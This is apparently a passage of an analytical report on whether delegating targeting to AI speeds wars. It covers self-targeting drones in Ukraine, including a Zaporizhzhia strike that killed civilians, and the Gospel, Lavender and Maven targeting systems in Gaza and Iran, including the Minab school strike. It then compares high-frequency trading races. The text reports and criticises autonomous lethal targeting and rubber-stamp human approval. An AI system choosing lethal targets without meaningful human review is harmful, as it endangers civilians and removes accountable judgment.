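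Russia was the first to introduce machine-vision guidance at the front, with the Lancet-3 in mid to late 2023. The Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced in February 2024 that Ukraine would soon have an equivalent, and Ukrainian forces demonstrated machine-vision drones in March. Based on dates from the Institute for the Study of War, Ukraine took three to nine months to produce a working demonstration. The Lancet's automatic lock-on malfunctioned for much of that time, which reduced the advantage Russia gained from its lead.

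A demonstration also comes well before an armed force has the drones in large numbers. Russian developers first tested the Tyuvik, a light attack drone with similar guidance, in June 2024, and announced serial production eleven months later. If Ukraine took as long to get from demonstration to production, it needed well over a year in all to match the advance.

Because machine vision was slow to mature, both armies turned to fibre-optic control. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable that carries commands and video instead of radio. Jamming can't affect it, and the pilot sees a clear picture all the way to impact. However, the cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break. Wire-guided missiles have used the same idea for decades. Russian forces began causing Ukraine serious problems with these drones in mid-2024, and in June 2025 Ukraine was still trying to catch up with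 Russian production.

Both armies have hung nets over roads and gun positions. These can stop a drone whether it is radio-controlled, fibre-optic or self-guided, though a pilot may find a gap that software would miss. Decoys and camouflage affect people and machines differently. CSIS reports that software can identify decoys that fool the human eye, but only if engineers keep retraining it as the enemy changes its methods. The Institute for the Study of War found that Lancets in combat footage hit artillery and rocket launchers but did not go after camouflaged targets.

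Another response has been to attack drones with drones. By mid-2025 Ukraine was flying FPV interceptors against Russian drones, and Russia was training a new drone, the V2U, to evade them in flight. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reported this, citing Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio.

The order of events is least certain for drones that choose their own targets. The Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist in October 2023 that its Scout drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment and had carried out a few attacks without human oversight. In June 2026 another Ukrainian manufacturer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, told the magazine about a test near Bakhmut two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that ten quadcopters were set to destroy everything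 they encountered and killed two Russian soldiers. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Both accounts come from companies that sell drones, and Kokhanovskyy also wants Ukraine to relax its rules against such attacks.

A Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert saw six V2Us flying together on 18 May 2025, their wings painted different colours so that the drones could recognise one another. Eight days later a Ukrainian start-up announced that its GOGOL-M, a "mother drone" that carries two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres, had completed its first autonomous missions. Eight days is too short to develop a mother drone, so the two sides must have been working on autonomous attack at the same time.

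| Advance | First mover | Response | Time taken | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming of fixed-frequency drones | Russia, 2022 | Skydio develops a drone that resists jamming | Up to two years | CSIS, from the company |
| Machine-vision lock-on | Russia, mid to late 2023 | Ukraine demonstrates its own, March 2024 | Three to nine months, longer for production | Institute for the Study of War |
| Fibre-optic control | Russia, mid-2024 | Ukraine still catching up in June 2025 | About a year or more | Institute for the Study of War |
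| FPV interceptors | Ukraine, by mid-2025 | Russia trains the V2U to evade them | Not known | Long War Journal, from one specialist |
| Drones that choose targets | Ukraine, by makers' accounts, 2023–24 | Russia flies the V2U, May 2025 | One to two years, if the accounts are true | Makers' claims; Institute for the Study of War |

These times are estimates based on first sightings and announcements. A weapon may be used in secret for months before anyone reports it, or announced before it works.

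### The attack in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city 14 kilometres from the front. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48. The New York Times reported in August that software had been choosing the drone's target (Kramer, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, 2026).

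The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model that looks like a toy aeroplane. According to the Ukrainian officers and drone experts Kramer interviewed, people had programmed it to fly to that petrol station. Once there, the software was to choose the exact point to hit, most likely a propane tank. The drone hit a wall before it reached one.

People therefore decided to attack a civilian site, and the machine selected which part of it to hit. The deaths resulted from a navigation failure and aren't evidence that the software mistook people for tanks. Luke Moffett, who has written a book on military AI, argues that the civilians weren't the target but that treating all fuel containers as targets probably amounts to a war crime. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes the attack as the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians.

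Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by an independent Russian news site, lists the evidence. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Molniyas recovered in the city had cameras but no antennas for communicating with a pilot. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the module in the drone that struck on 6 July wasn't encrypted, and that experts had found stored images of the terrain in it, as well as code showing which kinds of target the drone could recognise.

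A missing antenna is weak evidence of self-targeting, since a drone can follow a programmed route without one. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă”*, a Romanian version of the Times article, concedes this but adds that such a drone wouldn't need an Nvidia chip. However, a drone that navigates by comparing live video with stored images needs a capable computer, even if it then strikes a fixed point. The best evidence for self-targeting is therefore the code, which only the Ukrainian side has described.

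Nvidia confirmed from the Times's photographs that the computers were genuine, but those computers came from two other drones that had failed to explode. Meduza notes that the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. According to Meduza, Ukrainian investigators also examined that wreckage, so the evidence about that drone comes from them.

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian self-targeting drone killing civilians. A few months earlier, she had written in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) that Russia was continuing to develop the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". Both statements can be true if the earlier casualties were injuries, or if nobody had documented the drone's part in them as thoroughly.

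In this attack, self-targeting let Russia aim at part of a building without relying on a radio link that Ukraine could jam or a pilot it could find and kill. The attack offers little support for the idea that armies delegate targeting to be faster, because a petrol station doesn't move and a pilot with a working link could have spent several minutes choosing a fuel tank.

### How common self-targeting drones are

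Drone guidance that follows a target chosen by a person is now common. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it contracted for that year, and such drones later became more common. In November 2025 the Russian state arms company Rostec announced serial production of sights that use neural networks to identify targets for attack drones, according to Expert.

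Drones that choose their own targets seem to be much rarer. In May 2025 Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 V2U drones a day in groups of two to six, and the Institute for the Study of War regarded the flights as tests. For comparison, Ukraine's contracts for 2024 averaged about 5,500 drones a day. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an AI programmer in Ukraine's National Guard described the existing technology as "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and guidance in the final approach.

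Even the V2U may not have chosen its own targets on every flight. Ukraine's military intelligence says that the drone can search for and select targets, and Bondar writes that intercepted examples lacked the parts a pilot would need to control them. She concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. But C-UAS Hub's *Ukraine Reveals AI-Guided Russian Drone Built with Foreign Components* says that a pilot can also fly the V2U by video link, and Ukrainian air-defence experts told the Times that some of its tests covered only the final approach. Russia may have built several versions or changed the design over time.

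Ukrainian intelligence found an Nvidia Jetson module in a version of the Shahed, Russia's main long-range attack drone, but described only "potential" AI capabilities, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech*. The same computer can process video or help a drone navigate, so its presence doesn't prove that the drone chooses its own targets.

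By the summer of 2026 both sides were testing drones that chose their own targets. Russia had been flying AI-guided Molniya drones at Zaporizhzhia since May. Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, told the Times that Ukraine had tried a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea in recent months. He said it was used against fuel depots and military equipment and that no civilians had died. Small Wars Journal reported in June that Ukraine's rules prohibited fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, so the tests either had special permission or involved more human control than he implied.

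Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), an article about British officials who want to relax human control, reported that drones in Ukraine could increasingly choose their own targets when jamming cut off their pilots. The trend is real, but no public count shows what share of strikes hit targets the drones chose themselves.

### Why armies have automated

In most drone strikes, the flight takes minutes and the pilot needs only seconds to commit to a target, so the human decision takes up little of the total time. But if jamming makes most missions fail, a guidance system that works without a link to the pilot can more than double the number of hits, even if the decision takes just as long.

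A second motive is the shortage of people. Russia has far more soldiers, and Ukraine's commanders told CSIS that replacing people with machines in direct combat was an existential need. Drone pilots have also become prime targets. Both reasons favour drones that need less training and less attention from their pilots, but only the need for less attention is related to speed. Expert points out that an operator who controls more drones has to leave more decisions to the software.

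The connection could become stronger in air defence. Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people only for the last step. If one person took 20 seconds to approve each attack, approving all 64 would take more than 21 minutes, and by then many of the incoming drones would have passed. Several operators could share the work, as on a warship, but Ukraine is short of trained people. The pressure to delegate is therefore likely to be greater for interceptors than for attack drones, which have received most of the attention.

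### Whether moving first has paid

With the example payoffs in the delegation game, delegating first is worthwhile only if the lead lasts at least four periods. If a period is a month, most of the estimated lags are long enough. Ukraine needed three to nine months to demonstrate its own machine-vision guidance and about a year or more to match Russia's fibre-optic drones. On those figures, an army would gain by delegating first if it expects its rival to take about as long to follow.

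That result depends on how long the war is expected to last. The example's discount factor of 0.9 fits a government that expects about ten more months of war on average. A government that expects about 33 more months would use 0.97, and its lead would have to last 14 months to be worthwhile. The war in Ukraine was in its fifth year by the summer of 2026, so many governments would have underestimated its length and overvalued a short lead.

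The gain also takes time to build up. If early faults and slow production halve the average gain during the lead, the required lag rises from four months to eleven months with the shorter war, and to just over three years with the longer one. There is no evidence from drones in Ukraine of a lead lasting three years.

Each side may also be able to match the other's target-selection software faster than it matched earlier advances. Both can buy the same cheap computers, and Bondar found that companies based in the United States made more than half of the AI-related components recovered from Russian drones. Ukraine is very unlikely to lose access to technology that Russia obtains through resellers. CSIS reports that an enemy can copy hardware within weeks but needs much longer to copy encrypted software. Russia hadn't encrypted the computer used in the Zaporizhzhia attack, however, so Ukraine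 obtained the stored images and the list of target types. A defender who knows that a drone is programmed to find propane tanks can cover the real ones and put out painted barrels as decoys.

The game also assumes that each side bears the harm *c* from its own machines' accidents, but the people killed in Zaporizhzhia were Ukrainians. A government that cares little about enemy civilians will disregard such deaths, and will therefore delegate for a smaller or shorter lead than the game predicts. It still has a reason for caution, because a drone ordered to attack everything it finds endangers any friendly soldiers in the area.

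The record can be read in two ways. One reading is that leads are too brief to decide much. The enemy took no more than about two years to copy or counter each advance with a known date, and none of these advances ended the war. The other reading is that a succession of brief leads can be worth as much as a long one. If an army introduces an advance every six months and its enemy takes six months to match each, the first army is always ahead. If the two take turns introducing advances, each is ahead half the time and neither gains on balance, but an army that stopped innovating and only copied would be behind half the time and never ahead.

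The second reading is a good argument for innovating quickly, and Ukrainian units that faced fibre-optic drones without enough of their own would probably agree. It is a weaker argument for delegating the decision to fire, because neither side has stayed ahead throughout, and most of the gains came from better radios, cables, guidance and production. Fibre-optic drones gave Russia one of its clearest leads, and a person controlled them until impact.

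## Faster target lists in Gaza and Iran

In Ukraine, software has mostly helped drones complete an attack. In Gaza and Iran, Israel and the United States used it earlier in the kill chain, to propose targets. A weapon such as Phalanx finds a target and fires at it, whereas this software only adds an entry to a list, such as a building, its coordinates and the reason for attacking it. No attack happens until people approve the entry and send an aircraft or missile. An army that works this way hasn't delegated the engagement decision, however many targets the software proposes.

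But a person can approve every strike and still add little judgment. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. An officer with an hour for each target, access to the raw intelligence and permission to refuse might catch 70 of the mistakes. The same officer might catch only five with 20 seconds and a one-line summary. The army could truthfully say in either case that a human approved each strike, but it would hit 30 wrong targets in the first case and 95 in the second.

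More time helps only if the officer has information that the software lacked. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had very little such information. People also tend to trust a machine's recommendation, a habit known as automation bias. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) quotes Nilza Amaral, a researcher at the British institute Chatham House, who fears that human approval could become "a mere formality".

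### The Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military has used two such systems in Gaza. Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel", mainly recommends places to bomb, and Lavender scores people. Most of what is publicly known about them comes from unnamed Israeli officers who spoke to the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call.

According to +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, the Gospel processes far more data than human analysts could and recommends sites to attack, including the homes of suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Each target file gives the number of civilians a strike on a home would probably kill. Commanders then set a general limit. Under "Collateral Damage 5", for example, officers may attack any target with five or fewer expected civilian deaths.

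Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war its new system produced 100 a day. That is a 730-fold increase, but it compares quiet years with a war. The number of targets the army struck is a better measure of the change.

| Israeli operation in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
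| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266–6,231 | 51 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| October 2023, first five days | 2,687 | 5 | 537 |

In 2021, with the new system running, the army struck targets no faster than in 2008 or 2012. The rate rose steeply only in 2023, and about half of the targets in those five days were "power targets", mostly high-rises and public buildings. Officers told the magazine that the army bombed these mainly to make civilians pressure Hamas. The army did not need artificial intelligence to find high-rises, so much of the increase probably came from looser rules about what to attack.

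The software may have mattered more for how long the bombing could continue. According to the magazine's sources, the air force ran out of militarily valuable targets within ten days to three weeks in 2014 and 2021. In 2023 it still had targets after nearly two months. A senior officer told the Jerusalem Post that the army could now generate targets faster than it attacked them. Generating targets even faster would then not increase the number of strikes, which is limited by aircraft and bombs.

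Producing targets faster can lower the quality of the list. An officer from the unit that prepares the targets said there was no time to study each one closely, and that his superiors judged the staff by how many targets they produced.

In April 2024, the same magazine published six intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, in an article that Progressive Hub republished. The article quotes a book in which the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100, based on how many characteristics of a militant they matched. Its list reportedly held up to 37,000 people at one point. According to the officers, the army knew the system was right only about 90 per cent of the time (Fortune, 2024). One source said officers usually spent about "20 seconds"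 on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male (Longreads, 2024).

If the 90 per cent figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. Checking that the target is a man would exclude only the women among them. If a fifth of the 3,700 were women, the check would raise the list's accuracy from 90 to about 92 per cent.

Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 12,300 hours at 20 minutes each. Fifty officers working eight hours a day could complete the longer review in about a month, and by Kochavi's account, the army's target division had hundreds of staff. Someone would still have to check before each strike who was in the house, but the army had enough people to spend longer on the evidence against each person. If the officers' accounts are right, the army chose short reviews and was not forced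 into them by the speed of the software.

The Israeli military (IDF) says it is "completely false" that the two systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them for strikes that violate international law. It calls them tools that help analysts cross-reference intelligence. In a statement reported by The Washington Times (2024), it denied using any AI system to identify terrorist operatives and said its analysts must examine each target independently.

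The denial of autonomous selection doesn't conflict with the officers' accounts, since the officers also said that people approved the strikes. The disagreement is over how carefully those people checked the targets. Human Rights Watch (2024) could not document when and where the army used the tools. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but says that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the systems. Several officers' testimony is reasonable evidence that very short reviews took place, but much weaker evidence of how common they were.

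### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American staff planned their strikes with the Maven Smart System, built mainly by the software company Palantir. Britain is developing its own targeting network.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how Maven works. In 2024 the version used by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition software marks possible targets in satellite and drone pictures with yellow boxes, and an analyst confirms or rejects each label. Maven then lists the units that could strike the target and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Before Maven, staff moved this information by hand between eight or nine separate systems. Since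 late 2024 Maven has also included Anthropic's language model Claude, which can draw up and rank target lists on request.

Much of the time saved had been spent collecting data rather than making judgments. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If that is roughly right, software that did all the collecting would make them about 33 times as fast, even if the analysis took as long as before.

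In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, cites a more modest claim from The Economist that, with Maven, a tenth as many people could plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War. Neither figure comes from the war with Iran, and an exercise doesn't show how many errors a staff of 20 would miss in a real war.

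Estimates of the time saved in Iran vary. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut hours of work on target lists to several minutes (*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools turned hours and sometimes days of work into seconds. He added that humans would always make the final decision to shoot (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

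American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before Maven. They had hit 5,500 by 11 March and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 after 38 days. These totals work out to about 410 targets a day between the first day and 11 March, and about 290 a day after that. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks.

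The pace fell by about 70 per cent. If software had set it, it should have held steady or risen as the staff gained practice. A better explanation is that the first day's targets were ready in advance. The Israeli military said that the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the war. After the first day, the planes had to fly further missions, and the most obvious targets were gone.

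Palantir's executives make much larger claims. Its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told Bloomberg TV that people would look back on Iran as the first large combat operation driven by AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). Its chief executive, Alex Karp, said that cutting a kill chain from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. Both men are selling the product, and the company and the Pentagon declined to tell Al-Monitor how it had performed in the war. A kill chain also includes the weapon's flight to its target. At about 880 kilometres an hour, a Tomahawk cruise missile needs some 40 minutes to reach a target 600 kilometres away.

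### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawks hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Iranian state media put the total at 175 or more.

In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in another strike that day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Its report isn't binding. A White House spokeswoman replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI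 and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

The Pentagon began its own investigation in March. In October, its leaders planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. The public therefore knows of the report's contents only from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters.

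By their account, the error began with old data. The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite pictures analysed by the Washington Post show the site walled off by 2016, and painted walls and a football pitch there in 2018. An American analyst noticed changes to the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and staff loaded the site into Maven with the other potential targets.

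According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, the New York Times found that targeting officials had used satellite imagery that was about seven years old and didn't show the school. A picture taken in 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch, so the imagery was probably older than that or nobody examined it closely. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence.

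The officials also told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said the feature had already caught some anomalies.

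In March, officials had told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error, not new technology. The two accounts are compatible. The database was wrong before Maven received it, and a former senior official told the Post he would be surprised if the site hadn't already been on a target list. Maven probably contributed by allowing each person who handled the target to assume that the software had checked it.

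Haste and staff cuts made a proper check less likely. The administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalise targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 per cent, leaving one of ten staff at Central Command. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site.

If a fresh check of each of the first day's 1,000 targets had taken an hour, a team of 25 could have finished in one working week, and the original ten in two and a half. The one person left would have needed almost six months. The officials weren't sure that a civilian-harm review would have caught the mistake, but the school had been there for about a decade, so people could have checked it at human speed.

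### When removing human approval saves time

If a strike takes 20 minutes from detection to impact and human approval takes two of those minutes, removing approval saves 10 per cent of the time. The saving is larger if the other steps are faster or if many targets are waiting for the same few officers. The table assumes that approval takes two minutes per target and that all other steps can proceed in parallel.

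| Situation | Last strike lands, with approval | Last strike lands, without approval | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target, other steps take 18 minutes | 20 minutes | 18 minutes | 10% |
| One target, other steps take 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 minutes | 40% |
| 300 targets at once, 30 officers | 38 minutes | 18 minutes | 53% |
| 300 targets at once, one officer | 10 hours 18 minutes | 18 minutes | 97% |

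An army that speeds up every step except human approval therefore creates pressure to remove that approval. Systems such as Maven could create this pressure even if nobody intends it, because the officer's approval grows from a tenth of the delay to nearly half.

Adding officers can shorten a queue. With 300 officers, the 300 targets again take 20 minutes, and the time saving returns to 10 per cent. In an opinion piece, *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, the campaigner Hehir (2026) says the United States reportedly aims to carry out 1,000 strikes in an hour. At two minutes per target, that would require 34 officers approving targets without a break, a small number for an air force that can launch that many strikes.

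The sustained pace in Iran required far fewer officers. Approving 500 targets a day at two minutes each takes less than 17 hours of work. Even at 20 minutes each, it takes 167 hours, which 21 officers can cover in eight-hour shifts. They can also approve fixed targets, such as buildings, before the aircraft takes off, so that approval doesn't delay the strike.

Removing an approval step matters more when targets are fleeting. Suppose a missile launcher is equally likely to drive off at any moment and stays for ten minutes on average after a drone detects it. The chance that it is still there after *t* minutes is e^(−*t*/10). If a strike takes 20 minutes, that chance is 13.5 per cent. Removing a two-minute approval shortens the process by 10 per cent and raises the chance to 16.5 per cent, which produces 22 per cent more hits. The gain is the same however long the other steps take, because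 it depends only on the ratio of the approval time to the launcher's average stay. If the launcher stays for two hours on average, the gain is less than 2 per cent.

Militaries are therefore most tempted to delegate targeting decisions to machines when the targets are moving launchers or missiles in flight. The Gospel and Maven mostly listed homes, headquarters and factories, and delegating those decisions would have gained very little. Lavender's targets did move, but the army often waited for them to go home, where a person usually stays for hours.

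### Whether faster lists decided either war

Gaza is a good test of whether a long lead wins wars, because Hamas never had anything like the Gospel. In the delegation game, Hamas's matching lag was longer than the war. Yet according to the magazine's investigation, the early bombing seems to have done little damage to Hamas's military infrastructure in northern Gaza. On the fourteenth day, the Israeli commentator Avi Issacharoff wrote that Hamas's military arm did not appear to have suffered significant harm. The war continued, with pauses, until a ceasefire in October 2025. Israel killed most of Hamas's senior commanders in those two years, but nobody outside its military can say how much of that was due to faster lists.

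Hamas already had tunnels as a countermeasure, and its senior members went underground as soon as the fighting started. The Gospel then helped the army find the homes of junior members, so each addition to the target list was likely worth less than the one before.

American planners hoped to paralyse Iran's armed forces before they could respond. But Iran attacked American bases in the war's opening hours, and an Army report described this as the most intense sustained aerial attack on US forces since the Second World War, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. Air defences stopped most of the attacks, but a drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on the war's second day.

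The war was still unresolved in December, more than nine months after the first strikes. Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026) reported that the United States was blockading Iran's shipping and had turned back 163 vessels, while Iran claimed its mines were hitting tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump said he could end the war "very quickly", but he was relying on a blockade, which is one of the slowest ways to fight.

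Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, had given reasons to expect something like this in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), an article in the journal International Security. They argue that AI makes prediction easier, where prediction means using the data one has to fill in information one lacks. A decision also requires judgment about which outcomes matter and how much. Making prediction easier increases the value of data and judgment, just as cheap printers increase the demand for ink. They therefore conclude that AI will make good data and human judgment more important in war.

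Suppose software gives a 90 per cent chance that a building is a headquarters. Destroying a headquarters is worth 10 to the attacker, and hitting the wrong building counts as a loss of 50. A strike is then worth (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 50) = 4 on average, so the attacker should go ahead. If hitting the wrong building counts as a loss of 100, the strike is worth 9 − 10 = −1, and the attacker shouldn't. The prediction is the same in both cases, and only a person can judge whether the loss is 50 or 100. Commanders can weigh each prediction when there are ten a day, but with 1,000 they are likely to set a general rule such as "Collateral Damage 5", and a mistake in the rule then affects every strike made under it.

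Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect enemies to respond by attacking the data and judgment that AI relies on. An enemy can hide, put out decoys, mix with civilians, or create situations where the right response is unclear. They therefore predict that wars fought with AI will bring more uncertainty and controversy, with few quick victories for machines. Gaza's tunnels fit this prediction. At Minab, however, the problem was an out-of-date American database rather than enemy deception.

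Human judgment also depends on good information. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger officer who argues against delegating such decisions to machines, describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to enemy fighters in one place, so he authorised his men to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. He concludes that machines can compute but not judge. His story supports a narrower claim, because he used judgment and was still wrong. He accepts that software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have helped.

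Advocates of speed can reply that a fast enough campaign can paralyse an enemy without good judgment about each target. Suppose that a country's defence depends on 1,000 sites and that its engineers can repair 200 a day. If an attacker hits 150 a day, the engineers can keep up. If the attacker hits 400 a day, a net 200 go out of action each day and all 1,000 are disabled in five days. If a tenth of those strikes hit the wrong place, the campaign takes just over six days. Militarily, the errors delay the attacker by little more than a day, but about 250 strikes would hit the wrong places.

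In Klare's summary, US military officials value Maven's speed because it lets American forces disable Iran's capabilities too quickly for Iran to rebuild them. This is the best argument for faster lists, and Iran's attack on the American bases might have been heavier without the first day's strikes. The argument is most convincing for targets that are few, fixed and slow to replace, such as the radars and batteries among the 1,500 air-defence targets on the White House's list. But Iran killed the soldiers in Kuwait and threatened shipping in the Strait of Hormuz with drones launched from trucks and mines laid from small boats, which are numerous, mobile and quick to replace.

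## High-frequency trading, a speed race that has been measured

Scharre's argument that competition could push humans out of targeting decisions draws on stock trading, where competition has already pushed them out of most trades. People handled the large majority of trades in the 1990s, and computers now handle almost all of them. Trading also leaves much better records than war, because exchanges log the time of each order to a tiny fraction of a second. Researchers can therefore measure who was faster, by how much, and what the lead earned.

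In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre argues that countries are not in an arms race over military AI. The definition he uses requires military spending to grow abnormally fast, at more than 10 per cent a year. American military spending on AI research was about $5 billion in 2020, or 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. Scharre mainly fears an "arms race in speed", like the one biologists describe between predators and prey, in which both sides evolve to be faster and neither gains on the other. His example is high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within thousandths of a second or less.

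### How a stale offer starts a race

Most of the evidence concerns latency arbitrage, which means profiting from a price that is briefly out of date. For example, a fund in New York holds the shares of the S&P 500 index, and traders in Chicago buy and sell futures, contracts whose value follows the same index. The two prices should move together. Suppose firm A is offering to sell shares in the fund at $100.02 when the Chicago price jumps, so that a share is now worth $100.10. A sends a message to cancel its offer, but nine other firms have seen the same jump, and each sends an order to buy. The exchange processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buyer's message arrives before A's, the buyer gains 8 cents a share at A's expense.

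This happens even if all ten firms are equally fast, because A's cancellation then arrives first only one time in ten, and A loses money on the other nine jumps. Budish (2023) points out in *Viewpoint*, a talk on a decade of this research, that nobody needs secret information to make these profits, because every firm sees the same public price. A covers its expected losses by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices, so ordinary investors pay for them.

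### What the records show

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) reported the first detailed measurements, using exchange data accurate to the millisecond for the Chicago futures and the New York fund from 2005 to 2011. The median arbitrage opportunity between them lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points, or $4 per futures contract. Competition had made firms much faster without reducing the profit per opportunity. Arbitrage between this one pair of assets was worth about $75 million a year.

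Firms paid a lot for small gains in speed. In 2010 Spread Networks spent $300 million on a straighter cable between New York and Chicago, which cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon made the cable obsolete, because microwaves travel through air faster than light travels through glass.

A person needs a quarter of a second to react, and even in 2005 the median opportunity lasted less than half that long. The data therefore cover a race between machines that began after people had stopped competing. They can't show what the first firms gained by replacing their human traders, which would be the closest parallel to delegating the decision to fire a weapon.

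Ordinary market data also leave out the losers of each race, since an order that arrives too late changes nothing on the exchange. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, solved this problem with 2.2 billion messages from the London Stock Exchange, covering 43 trading days in 2015. The messages included failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. They counted a group of messages as a race if it met four conditions:

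- At least two traders acted on the same stock, at the same price and on the same side of the market.
- At least one of them tried to take the offer, whether or not another tried to cancel it.
- At least one attempt succeeded and at least one failed.
- The second message came too soon after the first to be a reaction to it.

For the last condition, they added the time the exchange took to respond to the first message to the fastest reaction time they observed from any trader, 29 microseconds (millionths of a second), and capped the total at 500 microseconds.

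The average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median margin was 46 microseconds. A stock's races took up a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for 22 per cent of the value traded. In about 4 per cent of races, the first message to reach the exchange lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

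Races were worth about £2 on average, and a fifth of them lost money when measured a second later. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races, but even the most successful won only 21 per cent and was the first loser in another 18 per cent.

Aquilina and colleagues estimated that the races cost other traders about half a basis point, or roughly 50 pence on a £10,000 trade, and that ending them would reduce the cost of trading by 17 per cent. They put the total winnings worldwide at about $5 billion a year in shares alone, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, though they extrapolated this from nine weeks of trading on one exchange.

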